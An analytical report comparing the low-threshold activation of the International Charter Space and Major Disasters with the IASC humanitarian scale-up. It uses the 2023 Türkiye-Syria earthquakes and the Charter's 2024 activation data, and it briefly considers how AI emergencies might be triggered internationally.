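# Low-threshold activation in international disaster cooperation, and its lessons for AI emergencies

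## What does it mean to trigger an international emergency response?

International emergency response mechanisms are standing arrangements under which governments, international organizations and companies help with a disaster on terms agreed in advance. They cover disasters such as earthquakes, floods, epidemics and nuclear accidents, and each has a rule for when it starts. Two of these mechanisms have very different starting rules. Through the International Charter Space and Major Disasters, space agencies and satellite operators supply free images of disaster areas. The humanitarian system-wide scale-up mobilizes the whole international humanitarian system for one crisis, for a limited time.

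To activate the International Charter Space and Major Disasters, an official at a national disaster agency telephones a duty desk and sends in a form. According to the Charter's *Charter Activation Process*, an operator on duty at all hours checks who is calling and whether the form is correctly completed before passing the request on. The rules for a humanitarian system-wide scale-up are set by the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), the forum in which UN agencies and other large aid organizations coordinate their work. Under the IASC's *Protocol 1. Humanitarian System-Wide Scale-Up Activation* (2018), the Emergency Relief Coordinator, the UN's most senior humanitarian official, makes the final decision after consulting the heads of those organizations.

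Both mechanisms were used after the earthquakes that struck southern Türkiye and northern Syria on February 6, 2023. The first shock came at 1:17 a.m. UTC. Türkiye's disaster agency, AFAD, requested satellite help, and the Charter's *Kahramanmaras earthquakes in Türkiye* (2023) records an activation that same morning. The Emergency Relief Coordinator decided on a scale-up on February 14, eight days after the earthquakes, although the protocol allows 48 hours. According to the official review, the IAHE Steering Group's *Inter-Agency Humanitarian Evaluation of the Response to the Earthquakes* (2025), the decision was delayed because the agencies' emergency directors had to consider both the Turkish government's view of an international response and access to the parts of Syria outside government control.

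The comparison somewhat favors the Charter, because activating it only sets satellites and mapmakers to work, while a scale-up commits money, staff and senior leadership across many organizations. The first usable information from the Charter can also take one or two days to arrive, as its members acknowledge in *Voices from the Ground*. The eight-day delay was in the collective decision to scale up, and some aid began before it. The IAHE Steering Group found that international search-and-rescue and UN disaster-assessment arrangements started immediately, particularly for Türkiye, and that individual agencies sent staff and opened nearby stocks, often before the scale-up began.

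### Notification, activation and declaration

A trigger is an act by an authorized body that starts a prearranged response. "Raising the alarm" can mean this, but it can also mean passing on a worry or officially announcing that a disaster has happened. Confusing these three acts causes practical problems.

- **Notification** is passing on information about an event without deciding that it is an emergency.
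- **Activation** is the start of a prearranged response, such as tasking satellites or sending staff.
- **Declaration** is an official finding that an emergency exists, whether or not a response follows automatically.

Suppose a pupil smells smoke outside a school laboratory and tells a teacher, which is a notification. The teacher breaks the glass on the fire alarm, which is the trigger. The building empties and a fire engine sets out, which is the activation. A fire officer then inspects the laboratory, finds a fire and pronounces the building unsafe, which is a declaration. Any of these can happen without the others. The teacher might hear about the smoke and do nothing. The fire engine might arrive to find no fire, in which case there has been a full activation but there is no emergency to declare. And an inspector who finds a cracked beam can declare the building unsafe even if no fire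 engine is sent.

The international rules for epidemics include a clear example of notification. Under the IASC's *Humanitarian System-Wide Scale-Up Activation for Infectious Disease Events*, the head of the World Health Organization must inform the UN Secretary-General and the Emergency Relief Coordinator of any public health event that the organization rates as high or very high risk at regional or global level. This alerts them, but whether to scale up is still to be decided. The Charter is close to pure activation, because satellites can start work on a flood even if no one has determined that it is an international emergency.

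The scale-up is harder to classify because it is formally an activation, but people in the system also treat it as a declaration. The IASC describes it as an internal designation, unsuitable for publicity, which neither ranks the severity of a crisis nor depends on the affected government declaring an emergency. Yet the emergency handbook of UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, says that the coordinator "declares a scale-up activation". Tyler and Gorgeu (2024), in *IASC System-Wide Scale-Up Mechanism*, drew on 63 interviews with aid officials and donors and found that activations had come to serve as public statements of how urgent a crisis was. This made them hard to end. Officials feared that ending one would suggest that the crisis was over and that money and attention would go elsewhere, and they hesitated over Ukraine for this reason. The fear may be exaggerated, since donors told Tyler and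 Gorgeu that they relied more on their own assessments and political interests than on activations.

### Four questions for comparing mechanisms

Mechanisms as different as a satellite service and a humanitarian mobilization can be compared by asking who may trigger each one, on what evidence, who can refuse, and what happens once it is triggered.

Some systems let any one of many entitled bodies start a response (distributed triggering), while others require a single office to decide first (a central declarer). The Charter uses distributed triggering. Its *Register as an Authorized User* opens registration to any national disaster management authority, or its delegated agency, that can download and use maps and handle its requests in English. Once registered, an authorized user may also make a proxy request, which is a request on behalf of somebody else. USGS's *Activation Process*, for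 instance, explains that the US Geological Survey can request images for federal, state, local or international agencies. Organizations can therefore get a response started without being authorized users themselves. The scale-up has a central declarer, though any head of an IASC organization can ask the coordinator to call a meeting about a possible scale-up.

A threshold is the severity, evidence or agreement required before a trigger takes effect. For the Charter, the US Geological Survey asks its partners for little more than a contact, the type of event, the area and the date. The Charter's limits mostly concern the kind of event. According to UN-SPIDER's *International Charter Space and Major Disasters*, it can be activated only for fast-onset disasters of natural or technological origin, and only within roughly the first ten days, so a drought does not qualify regardless of how many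 people it kills. For a scale-up, the coordinator needs an assessment of the crisis against five criteria: its scale, its urgency, its complexity, the capacity available to respond, and the risk of failing the people affected.

*Who can refuse?* A gatekeeper is a person or body that checks a request and can stop it. A gatekeeper who confirms the caller's identity and looks for blank boxes on a form has little room to turn away a genuine request, but one who judges whether the disaster is bad enough has much more. Responders can also refuse after a gatekeeper approves a request. Charter members task their satellites only if they can meet the request, and a scale-up leaves each aid organization free to decide about its own emergency procedures.

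Triggering the Charter produces maps. A scale-up brings a senior coordinator, emergency funds and a public appeal for money, all on a timetable of days. Both consist of assistance measures, which offer data, experts or services and compel nobody. Restrictive measures, such as closing an airport, stop or limit someone's activity. The type of measure affects how serious a mistake is and who bears the consequences. An unnecessary satellite pass uses up some operators' time, whereas an unnecessary closure affects people who never agreed to it.

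### What "low threshold" can mean

People may call a mechanism "low-threshold" because many bodies can trigger it, because weak or incomplete evidence is enough, or because the request needs few approvals. These conditions can vary independently. For example, a school could let any pupil set off the fire alarm, but only on seeing flames. It could let only the head teacher set it off, but allow her to act on a hunch. Or it could let any member of staff set it off on smelling smoke, provided that a colleague agrees.

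The scale-up shows that a mechanism can have a high threshold in one of these three respects and a lower one in another. It is declared centrally, but its evidence rule is fairly permissive and was plainly written for decisions on incomplete information. The coordinator is supposed to decide within 48 hours, while the fuller analysis of the situation is not due until 72 hours after the crisis begins. The IASC also wants the first emergency money released on a "no regrets" basis, without waiting to be certain that it will be needed.

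In February 2023, the destruction was obvious enough to start international search and rescue immediately. The IAHE Steering Group attributes the eight days to consultation and access, so a weaker evidence test would probably have saved very little time. Fewer consultations might have saved more, but might also have meant sending help that the Turkish government had not agreed to receive. A proposal to "lower the threshold" is therefore too vague to be useful unless it specifies which part of the rule should change.

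### Polycentric regimes and their trouble with emergencies

Distributed triggering is one form of what political scientists call a polycentric arrangement. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren introduced the idea in a 1961 study of American metropolitan areas, where many separate public and private bodies supplied services such as water and policing. The three disagreed with scholars who thought this chaotic and wanted a single metropolitan government. They argued that many formally independent centers of decision could behave as a coherent system if they took one another into account, whether by competing, by making contracts and cooperating, or by turning to a central mechanism to settle conflicts. They said researchers would have to investigate whether this happened in each case.

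Elinor Ostrom, who received the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, began her research with groundwater in California, where public and private water producers were overdrawing a coastal basin and drawing in seawater. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared police departments. They found no case in which a large centralized department outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighborhoods across a range of indicators. In 80 metropolitan areas, they rarely found several departments duplicating a service to the same residents.

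A polycentric regime is governance by many partly independent centers of decision that take account of one another. It differs from decentralization, in which a central authority delegates some of its power and can take it back. Scholars have since applied the idea of polycentric governance to international affairs. *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities* (2026), which applies it to mining on the Moon, contrasts it with a monocentric model in which governments are the only important actors and their territorial jurisdictions are clearly separated. In a polycentric regime, jurisdictions often overlap, and companies and other private bodies can also be centers of decision.

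The Ostroms' evidence comes largely from services that people run every day for years. Water producers could meet monthly, sue each other, and try again. An emergency leaves little time for such adjustments. The centers may act late because each expects another to act. They may also duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way.

All of these failures occurred in the response to the 2023 earthquakes. Senior humanitarian leaders and the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organization, asked governments to send search-and-rescue teams into areas outside the Syrian government's control. The governments did not send them, saying that the Syrian state had not requested help there. The IAHE Steering Group concluded that people suffered and died unnecessarily. Early assessments of survivors' needs overlapped, ran late and produced inconsistent data. Organizations new to the area set up cash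 payments that did not always follow the approach others had agreed on.

Satellite mapping went better, even with several centers involved. A map by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, JRC (2023), lists activations of the Charter, of the EU's Copernicus mapping service and of UNOSAT, the UN's satellite center, for the same disaster. The services were partly working together. Copernicus was among the mapmakers for the Charter's Turkish activation. For Syria, the international Red Cross federation activated UNOSAT, which then triggered the Charter, according to UNITAR's *UNOSAT emergency mapping service activated over Syria and Türkiye following major earthquakes* (2023). The Charter's *Earthquake in Syrian Arab Republic* (2023) dates that activation to the day of the earthquakes and names UNOSAT as its project manager. Some maps may still have overlapped, but the centers were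 at least taking account of one another in the Ostroms' sense.

Even in the humanitarian system, which has a central declarer, some agencies can activate emergency responses on their own. A comparison of emergency rules published by the IASC (2024) shows that the UN's food and agriculture agency keeps the right to activate its response independently. The UN's migration agency can declare its highest internal level of emergency without a system-wide scale-up, and a system-wide scale-up can happen without that declaration. This helps explain how agencies could act in February 2023 while the collective decision was still pending.

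AI governance also appears to be becoming polycentric. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) expect overlapping institutions with none in authority over the rest, and warn that the lack of a coordinator could leave both gaps and redundancy. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, written by a humanitarian worker, points out that no designated international body coordinates responses to AI incidents, and asks who would decide that one had become an international emergency. A single office could have to declare an AI emergency before any joint response began, or any one of many entitled bodies could start a prearranged response on its own judgment, as a disaster agency does when it phones the Charter's duty desk. The right rule might also depend on the response, since lending experts to a government in difficulty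 is very different from suspending an AI system that millions of people use.

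## How does a request activate the International Charter?

In July 1999, UNISPACE III, a United Nations conference on outer space held in Vienna, recommended an integrated global system for dealing with disasters. According to the Canadian Space Agency's *A Global Response to Disasters*, the European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency, CNES, responded by proposing the International Charter Space and Major Disasters. Canada's agency signed in October 2000, and operations began that November.

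The Charter is a non-binding agreement among space agencies and satellite operators, and on paper it commits them to little. Under its founding document, *Text of the Charter* (2000), members cooperate voluntarily, exchange no funds, and use their "best endeavours" to find satellite time and supply data. The agreement renews automatically every five years, and any member can leave on 180 days' notice. Under the *Guidelines and information for entities applying for Charter Membership* (2016), members need not expand their resources or take on extra costs. The one demanding condition is that Charter work takes priority over everything on a member's satellites except the satellites' health and safety.

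### Members supply images and users ask for them

A country can call for help without joining the Charter. Authorized users trigger the Charter, and members supply the images. The Canadian Space Agency counts 17 members and 98 authorized users in 87 countries. Kenya, for example, has had an authorized user since 2022 but has no agency among the members. Companies such as Planet and Maxar also contribute data without being members.

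Membership is much harder to obtain than user status, and no agency has joined since 2018. Under Article 6.2 of the founding text, the Board examines each application within 180 days. It considers whether the applicant would add significantly to the Charter's capacity and bear a share of the common costs. Every existing member has a seat on the Board, and all of them must then agree. The 2016 guidelines also require applicants to submit an implementation plan and a data policy, host a site visit, attend a training session and undergo an operational readiness test. Applicants must state whether their satellites could take Charter orders three or four times a month and deliver images within hours or a few days.

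A single member can therefore keep a new supplier out, but the founding text does not require the members to vote before they use their satellites in a disaster.

### From the phone call to the map

Madagascar's disaster agency, BNGRC, has been an authorized user since 2018. In March 2024, Cyclone Gamane caused floods and landslides across the north and displaced 20,000 people. BNGRC activated the Charter and had high-resolution images and flood assessments within days, according to the Charter's *Universal Access*.

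A request to activate the Charter starts with a call to a confidential telephone number and a user request form. The caller has to supply only a few basic facts about the event, and the Charter's registration instructions do not list a death toll or a damage estimate among them.

An on-duty operator takes the call at any hour. The operator checks that the caller is an authorized user and that the form is correct, and neither check concerns the severity of the disaster. If the caller is not authorized or the form is incomplete, the request cannot proceed until the problem is fixed.

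The form then goes to the emergency on-call officer, who is also available day and night. Members take turns filling this post, though not all participate. The officer discusses the request and the extent of the disaster with the user, picks the satellites that can produce useful images soonest, and drafts a plan. Choosing satellites takes some skill because radar works in all weather and suits floods and oil spills, while optical images are better for damage to roads and buildings. The Executive Secretariat, a standing group with a representative from each member, writes guidelines in advance that match types of disaster to types of satellite, as the Charter's *Behind the Scenes* explains. Because some officers seldom handle a real activation, all of them do a refresher exercise twice a year. The Charter's description of the officer's job does not include refusing requests.

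Each member agency has an order desk, which receives the officer's orders and programs the agency's satellites. The desk must check whether a satellite can take the picture. If not, the desk may decline the order, but the user loses only one possible source of images and the activation continues.

Meanwhile, the Executive Secretariat appoints a project manager, who finds out what the user needs, works with the agencies on images, and coordinates the delivery of maps. Project managers often come from outside the member agencies. In 2024 they came from 36 organizations, including Yamaguchi University in Japan and Sri Lanka's disaster management center, according to the Charter's *Annual Report 2024*. The work is voluntary, so an organization can turn it down. A map-maker, whom the Charter calls a value-adding specialist, turns the images into maps of flooded land or collapsed buildings. The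 maps go to the authorized user or to whoever asked that user for help.

When the activation closes, the project manager asks the user how useful the maps were and writes a report. This is the closest the process comes to checking whether the activation was worthwhile, and it happens only after the satellites have collected their images.

Much of the benefit to the user comes from having a single desk to call. About 270 satellites contribute to the Charter. Without that desk, BNGRC would have had to find out which of them could image northern Madagascar that week, and then persuade each owner to help.

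### Who decides that there is a crisis?

None of these people declares an emergency. Article 4.3 of the founding text comes closest to requiring a declaration. Under it, a crisis exists "primarily" where the affected country and at least one "associated body" identify a crisis. The founders used "associated body" mainly for the rescue, civil protection, defense and security services of countries with a member agency. They apparently expected two parties, the affected country and a sponsor with a connection to the satellites. Today one organization can fill both roles, as BNGRC does when it requests images of its own country.

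Under Article 3.4, the authorities of a country struck by disaster were to make their request through an associated body, or through a cooperating body, such as a UN office, that was working with one. They could also approach the Charter's Secretariat directly, but they had to find an associated body as a partner before the members would intervene. In 2000, a government without a space agency could therefore request help but could not activate the Charter alone.

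The same article ends with a large exception. Nothing in it prevents members from "intervening on their own initiative", so they may photograph a disaster without being asked. The founders probably found it easier to allow this because satellites don't have to pass through border posts and an unnecessary image does little harm. Governments were much more hesitant about sending rescue teams into parts of Syria in February 2023.

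Members can also start before a disaster happens. The founding text's definition of a crisis includes the period immediately before a disaster, and Article 4.4 allows members to plan satellite time when there is only an alert. In 2023 the Charter received one request before a tropical cyclone arrived and another when it made landfall. The Charter's *2023 Annual Report* records that staff merged the two requests.

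Under Article 4.3, the Secretariat also handles all requests and can arrange action "once it has identified a crisis situation". Read literally, this lets the Secretariat judge for itself whether there is a crisis. The only test of severity in the text is the general definition of a disaster as a situation of great distress involving loss of life or large-scale damage to property, with no minimum figure for either.

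### Four routes to the same desk

Since 2010 the Charter has had four activation modes, which differ in who makes the request and for whom.

- **Mode 1:** an authorized user asks for help with a disaster in its own country.
- **Mode 2:** an authorized user makes a proxy request for a user in another country.
- **Mode 3:** the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) or the UN's satellite center, UNOSAT, makes a request for a UN user.
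- **Mode 4:** the Asian Disaster Reduction Centre makes a request for a national user in Sentinel Asia, a regional network for satellite help in disasters.

Requests to activate the Charter for a single storm can come through more than one organization. When Typhoon Yagi struck Southeast Asia in September 2024, the requests for Vietnam and Myanmar came through Sentinel Asia, and the request for Thailand came from UNOSAT on behalf of the UN's resident coordinator there.

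The UN route is nearly as old as the Charter. UNOOSA became a gateway for requests from UN agencies in July 2003, according to UN-SPIDER's *UNOOSA as a Cooperating Body to the International Charter Space*. The arrangement with UNOSAT later grew to include the international Red Cross federation, and the British government's *International Charter space data to support Red Cross and Red Crescent* described this as giving access to 190 national societies. The Syrian activation of February 2023 came through the UN route.

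Until 2012, a disaster agency usually needed a Charter member in its own country to use mode 1, and other agencies depended on somebody else to make the request. In 2007, the Group on Earth Observations, an international body that promotes the sharing of Earth observation data, had asked for access for its member states. The Charter consulted users in more than 15 African countries (International Charter Space and Major Disasters, 2014). On September 19, 2012, the members announced Universal Access, a policy that allows any national disaster management authority to register and make its own requests. The Charter's founders had left room for this in Article 5.3, which lets the Board authorize any entity, wherever it is, to act as an associated body.

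Australia was the first country to gain a user under the Universal Access policy, in 2013, and 55 more have followed. The policy lowered the threshold for activation because more bodies could trigger the Charter and newly registered agencies no longer needed a sponsor's agreement. Callers still had to produce much the same evidence.

Access is "universal" in that any country may apply to have its own authorized user, but only 87 countries have one, fewer than half of the UN's members. The rest still rely on proxy requests, and countries with their own users sometimes do too. UNOOSA triggered the Charter for Guatemala's wildfires in February 2024 and for floods in Uruguay that May, although both countries had gained authorized users in 2016. Whatever the reason in those cases, a second route is useful if a national agency is overwhelmed or out of practice.

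### Vetting users before the disaster

Authorized users have to provide very little during a disaster because the Charter's members vet them beforehand. Besides meeting the basic conditions for registration, an applicant should have a national mandate to coordinate emergency response. It sends a form and a cover letter to the Executive Secretariat. The Charter members review these and may ask for more information. The Board makes the final decision and confirms it in an official letter. If a country already has an authorized user, a second agency probably doesn't need to apply.

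The new user then signs a document that sets the procedures and contacts for future requests. It must also attend a training session and complete a simulated activation, which tests whether its staff can follow the steps and use what they receive. ESA ran four online sessions for current and future users in March and April 2024, with 23 participants. In February 2026, UN-SPIDER, the Charter and the University of Bonn trained 59 people from eight African countries in Nairobi, according to the Charter's *Strengthening Global Disaster Response*.

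The training for users covers when to activate the Charter as well as how. This may matter because the operator does not check how severe a disaster is. If users share a sense of which disasters are serious enough, they probably get some of it from this training.

Article 5.4 also requires the members to obtain promises from the bodies that request their help for a stricken country. Those bodies undertake to alert the Secretariat as soon as possible, supply the necessary details promptly, and use the information they receive only for agreed purposes. Afterwards, they must report on how they used it and assess each case. They also confirm that nobody will take legal action against the members over injury, damage or financial loss resulting from anything the members do or fail to do.

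The waiver lets members accept a request before they know how well they can meet it. Without it, a satellite operator might hesitate to help for fear of being held liable if rescuers acted on a mistaken map or waited for one that never came. Under the waiver, users bear this risk and have no legal remedy if the images are late, wrong or missing.

Vetting also takes time. An unregistered disaster agency can hardly complete it during a flood, so it has to find another body to make the request for it. The Charter acknowledges that some national authorities, especially in fragile and developing countries, lack the skills, resources or institutional arrangements to use satellite services. Requirements meant to prevent wasted effort can therefore exclude agencies that badly need help, and the UN route exists partly to reach them.

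### Narrow scope and the power to refuse

The Charter's limits also spare its staff some difficult decisions. The operator never has to weigh a famine against a flood, or decide whether to send one side in a war pictures of the other. Besides restricting activations to sudden disasters and setting a ten-day window for requests, the Charter excludes wars and refugee crises. It also excludes droughts, on the grounds that other satellite services can follow them without a rapid response. An activation generally lasts one to four weeks, although Article II of the founding text mentions reconstruction as well as emergency aid.

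The Charter excludes damage caused by armed conflict, but a flood in a war zone can still qualify. In November 2024, UNOSAT triggered the Charter for flooding in Gaza on behalf of the UN's humanitarian coordination office.

Some cases are harder to classify. In 2023 the Charter turned down a request about a flash flood in Russia, caused by a broken dam, as outside its scope. The annual report for that year calls the flood "non-natural", but this cannot be the whole explanation, because the Charter also covers technological accidents. It accepted requests that same year for an explosion in Guinea and a Chinese vessel missing in the Ross Sea, and in August 2024 it covered a flood at the Arbaat dam in Sudan. The Russian and Sudanese floods may have had different causes, but a disaster agency would struggle to predict from the published reason whether the Charter would cover another dam failure.

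Accounts also differ on who can refuse a request and why. The Charter's own step-by-step description mentions only that the operator checks identity and paperwork, and that members may then task their satellites "if it is possible". UN-SPIDER says members can reject a request if they judge other efforts to be better suited to the disaster. A USGS fact sheet adds that members quickly assess how severe the disaster is and whether their satellites have anything relevant to offer. The 2023 annual report refers to a "rejection mechanism", but the founding text contains no procedure for one.

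These accounts are compatible if both the operator and the members can refuse a request. The operator checks every request against criteria that a registered agency can easily meet. The members have wider discretion but seem to use it rarely. The Russian dam case is the only refusal in the 2023 report, and the 2024 report lists none. A valid request normally goes ahead unless somebody objects, whereas a humanitarian scale-up cannot begin until the Emergency Relief Coordinator agrees.

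## How often has the Charter been triggered wrongly, late or not at all?

The International Charter Space and Major Disasters turned down no valid requests in 2024. It received 89 requests, according to its annual report. Users withdrew three and staff merged two others into one, leaving 85 activations, the most in any year since the Charter began.

Five of the member agencies prepared the report. They listed the year's activations and deadliest disasters in enough detail for a rough estimate of false alarms and missed events, which they did not count themselves.

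### Withdrawals, refusals and false alarms

One of the three withdrawn requests, for floods in Bolivia, accidentally duplicated another request. An authorized user made the second by mistake and withdrew it after talking to the Charter's staff. The third was for images of the Dominican Republic ahead of a storm, which then changed course. The two merged requests were for the same storm, which struck Mozambique and then Malawi.

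Only the Dominican request looks like a false alarm in the everyday sense, and it ended before it could count as an activation. The official number of false alarms for 2024 is therefore zero, but this is weak evidence that all 85 activations were justified. The operator does not assess severity, so a correctly completed request for a minor flood would be accepted. A doubtful request may also be withdrawn after a conversation with staff, and the statistics would not show who had the doubts.

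No one decides afterward whether a disaster was serious enough, either. Project managers do ask users how useful the maps were. In the published ratings for 2024, 44% of respondents said that the service had greatly exceeded their expectations, 30% that it had exceeded them and 26% that it had matched them. The members give no response rate, and they say that collecting the questionnaires often delays the project managers' reports. Users also have little reason to say that they should not have requested maps they received for free.

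The images can't show whether an activation was a false alarm either. On November 3, 2025, UNOSAT requested help after a magnitude 6.3 earthquake near Mazar-e Sharif in Afghanistan. Early reports gave 20 deaths and 400 injuries. This was the International Charter's 1,000th activation, and the Charter acknowledged that the before-and-after images showed little damage. Its members argue that such images are still valuable. They have a point, since a rescue coordinator who learns that one district is intact can send teams to another, but by that standard hardly any activation would count as a false alarm.

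The Charter refused only one request in 2023 and 2024, which concerned a flood from a broken dam. Requests seem to have failed more often in earlier years, judging by the Charter's numbering. The Bolivian flood of March 2024 was call 993 but activation 866. If staff have numbered calls in sequence since 2000, 127 calls up to that point, about one in eight, never became activations of their own. In 2024, the figure was four out of 89. Some of the earlier calls may have been duplicates or tests, so the number of refusals is at most 127 and probably well below that.

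### Who makes the requests

Just over half of the 2024 activations began with a proxy request. The table compares that year with 2012, when the Charter announced its Universal Access policy, and with two recent years.

| Who made the request | 2012 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized user in the affected country | 17 | 28 | 35 | 41 |
| Authorized user in another country | 11 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
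| United Nations | 11 | 12 | 21 | 26 |
| Sentinel Asia | 1 | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Total | 40 | 50 | 63 | 85 |

Requests by one country for another have almost disappeared. There were only two in 2024, both made by New Zealand, for Samoa and Papua New Guinea. The UN and Sentinel Asia have taken over many of these requests. The Charter's members see the decline as a sign that Universal Access has succeeded. Countries' requests for themselves have more than doubled since 2012, but their share of the total rose only from 43% to 48%.

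Triggering is also more concentrated than the list of 98 authorized users suggests, with two offices starting 39 of the 85 activations in 2024. UNOSAT made 23 requests according to the members' list (22 according to their text), and the Asian Disaster Reduction Centre made 16 for Sentinel Asia. Excluding all proxy requests leaves 41 direct ones, from 27 countries and territories. Most of the 87 countries with an authorized user did not trigger the Charter for themselves that year, in many cases presumably because no disaster called for it.

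Some proxy requests concern countries that have their own authorized users. At least nine of the 26 UN requests did, including those for Kenya, Ethiopia and Colombia. UNOSAT often asks because a UN agency needs maps for its own operations. In 2024 it made requests on behalf of the World Health Organization, the World Food Programme and, most often, the UN's humanitarian coordination office. The annual report attributes all proxy activations since 2000, 55% of the total, to countries without authorized users, so it must overestimate those countries' share.

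In other cases the UN does make the request on behalf of a national agency. The International Charter's *Flood in Mozambique* reports that the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs did this for the country's disaster institute when floods hit in January 2026. The office's requests also introduce national agencies to the Charter. The International Charter's *Global Reach* reports that this has encouraged more countries to apply for their own access after an emergency.

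Proxies matter most in the deadliest disasters. According to its members, the Charter covered 17 of the 50 deadliest natural disasters of 2024. National users triggered four of those activations, for disasters in Chile, India, Spain and Brazil, while UNOSAT triggered seven and Sentinel Asia six. If only national agencies had been able to trigger the Charter, it might have missed many of these disasters, unless those agencies had acted once they knew that nobody else would.

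Some proxies also filter requests before they reach the Charter. Sentinel Asia handled 88 emergencies in 2024 and passed 16 to the Charter. UNOSAT supplied the project managers for 25 activations, so it often does much of the work created by its own requests. This probably discourages it from making requests without good reason.

### Counting the disasters that the Charter missed

The members measure coverage by comparing their activations with EM-DAT, a disaster database at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium. They leave out droughts and extreme temperatures, which the Charter does not cover. By their count, the Charter was activated for 53 of 550 natural disasters in 2024, or 9.6%. *Global Reach* repeats the percentage but gives a total of 393 disasters, which would make the share about 13%.

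The count of 17 covered disasters out of the 50 deadliest appears too low. Three disasters that the members marked as uncovered closely match activations on their own list: the June floods in Bangladesh, the June floods in Sri Lanka, and Typhoon Yagi in Thailand in September. The Thai case is clearly an error, because the same report names Thailand among the three countries with activations for Yagi.

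Two other matches are plausible. The 50 deadliest disasters include two floods in Sudan, and the Charter had two activations for Sudanese floods, but the members counted only one. The database also lists deadly landslides in Nepal in mid-July, a week after an activation for Nepalese floods. All five additions would bring the total to 22, which is also the number the members give in a comment on a graph elsewhere in the report. The true figure is probably between 20 and 22.

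That still leaves at least 28 deadly disasters without an activation. The next table shows the ten deadliest disasters of the year. The start dates come from EM-DAT, except for the Japanese earthquake, which struck a day earlier than EM-DAT lists.

| Disaster | Deaths | Began | Charter activated | Requested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood, Chad | 576 | August 1 | August 26 | UNOSAT |
| Earthquake, Japan | 491 | January 1 | January 2 | Sentinel Asia |
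| Cyclone, Myanmar | 460 | September 8 | September 12 | Sentinel Asia |
| Flood, Niger | 395 | June 11 | No | |
| Wildfire, Chile | 383 | February 1 | February 3 | National user |
| Landslide, India | 378 | July 30 | July 30 | National user |
| Flood, Pakistan | 368 | July 1 | No | |
| Flood, Afghanistan | 357 | May 10 | May 13 | UNOSAT |
| Flash flood, Kenya | 353 | March 24 | April 30 | UNOSAT |
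| Cyclone, Vietnam | 345 | September 6 | September 9 | Sentinel Asia |

Niger and Pakistan could have triggered the Charter themselves, because Pakistan has had an authorized user since 2014 and Niger since 2022. Tanzania and Uganda also had authorized users, but each had a disaster that killed more than 140 people and did not lead to an activation. Yemen had no user under Universal Access when floods killed 240 people there, but the UN could have requested an activation, as it had for an oil spill off Yemen that February.

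The members accounted for all 89 requests, so these gaps did not come from refusals. Apparently nobody requested an activation, and the lists do not show why. An agency may have been overwhelmed, forgotten that the Charter existed, or had other maps. The EU's Copernicus service carried out 89 rapid mapping activations of its own in 2024. The United States did not activate the Charter for the hurricane that killed 243 people there in late September, but it has plenty of satellites. A disaster missing from the Charter's list is therefore only a possible missed event.

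The record is much better for the worst disasters. The members report that someone triggered the Charter for all of the deadliest natural disasters between 2009 and 2024, from the 2010 Haitian earthquake, which killed more than 220,000 people, down to floods in India that killed about 1,900. Many organizations notice a disaster that large, and any of several can trigger the Charter. The gaps are among disasters that killed a few hundred people or fewer.

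The growth in activations has done little to close these gaps. According to *Global Reach*, the Charter has averaged 46 activations a year since 2007 and covered an average of 15 of each year's 50 deadliest disasters. In 2024 activations were nearly double that average, but coverage rose only to 17 by the members' count. The earlier figures may contain similar errors, so 17 is a safer comparison than 22. Most of the extra activations must have gone to less deadly disasters.

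### Are activations only for major disasters?

The members noticed that all 17 disasters they counted were among the year's 30 deadliest, and concluded that "the Charter is normally only activated for major disasters". The three clear omissions undermine the premise, since Bangladesh ranked 33rd, Thailand 47th and Sri Lanka 50th.

A larger problem is that the reasoning relies on the share of deadly disasters that had activations, when it should rely on the share of activations that were for deadly disasters. Between 63 and 68 of the 85 activations were for events outside the 50 deadliest disasters. Six of those were for oil spills, which the comparison with natural disasters leaves out, but most were for floods and storms with lower death tolls. The Cayman Islands alone had three activations.

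The members' figures still support a more modest claim, that users clearly take severity into account even though the operator does not test for it. The Charter covered 34% of the 50 deadliest disasters and about 7% of the other 500, so the deadliest disasters were nearly five times as likely to have an activation.

Deaths are also a poor measure of whether a request was justified. A typhoon in the Philippines in July 2024 killed 45 people and affected more than six million, while a landslide in China that January killed 44 and affected 500. The need for maps of a wide area was probably far greater in the Philippines. An oil spill may kill nobody and still need to be tracked by satellite, and a storm that kills few people can damage much of a small island state.

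The figures are also incomplete because, as the members point out, some disasters in the database have no official death toll. A disaster agency has to decide whether to request activation when it may know only that a river has burst its banks. Its request can be sensible given the evidence available at the time even if the final death toll is low, as with the storm that missed the Dominican Republic.

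### Late requests and late maps

Six of the eight activations in the table of the ten deadliest disasters came within four days of the disaster. The other two, for floods in Chad and Kenya, came 25 and 37 days after the start dates in the EM-DAT database, well outside the Charter's window of roughly ten days. But floods often come in waves, and EM-DAT may date a flood from the first wave while the caller was responding to a later and worse one. The delay in Kenya is still striking because the country had its own authorized user, yet the request eventually came from UNOSAT on behalf of the UN's environment agency.

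The Charter's timing was also uneven for Cyclone Chido in December 2024. It was active for Madagascar and Mozambique on December 13 but not for the French territory of Mayotte until December 17. France apparently did not wait for the Charter, since on December 16 the French newspaper *Libération* published an article about the French space agency's help for rescuers in Mayotte.

The Charter's staff act quickly once somebody calls, taking about two hours on average in 2024 to get from the first contact to the orders for satellite images. The emergency on-call officers took between three minutes and about four hours to acknowledge a request. Two cases took much longer. For an oil spill off Trinidad and Tobago, the user had marked out a very large area and could not be reached by telephone. For floods in Colombia, a software fault prevented one of the orders from going out.

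Images take longer. The first image taken after the disaster arrived within six hours in 13 of the 85 activations and within a day in another 15, together only a third of the total. *25 years of the Disasters Charter* (2025), a blog post about a public talk by two people who work on the Charter in France, gives a shorter time of 24 hours or less for agencies to receive their data. The two figures may measure different things, since a satellite can take a long time to pass over the right place and then deliver its image quickly.

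The last step is delivering the maps. The first map reached the user within one day in ten activations, and most commonly within four days. Actual delivery may have been slower than these figures suggest, because project managers often leave the time of delivery blank. Clouds cause some of the delay, since storms and floods tend to bring them and optical satellites cannot see through them. According to the blog post, it took a week to map all of Mayotte after Chido because of the weather. Radar can see through clouds, but it is little help in a flash flood, when the water may be gone before a satellite arrives.

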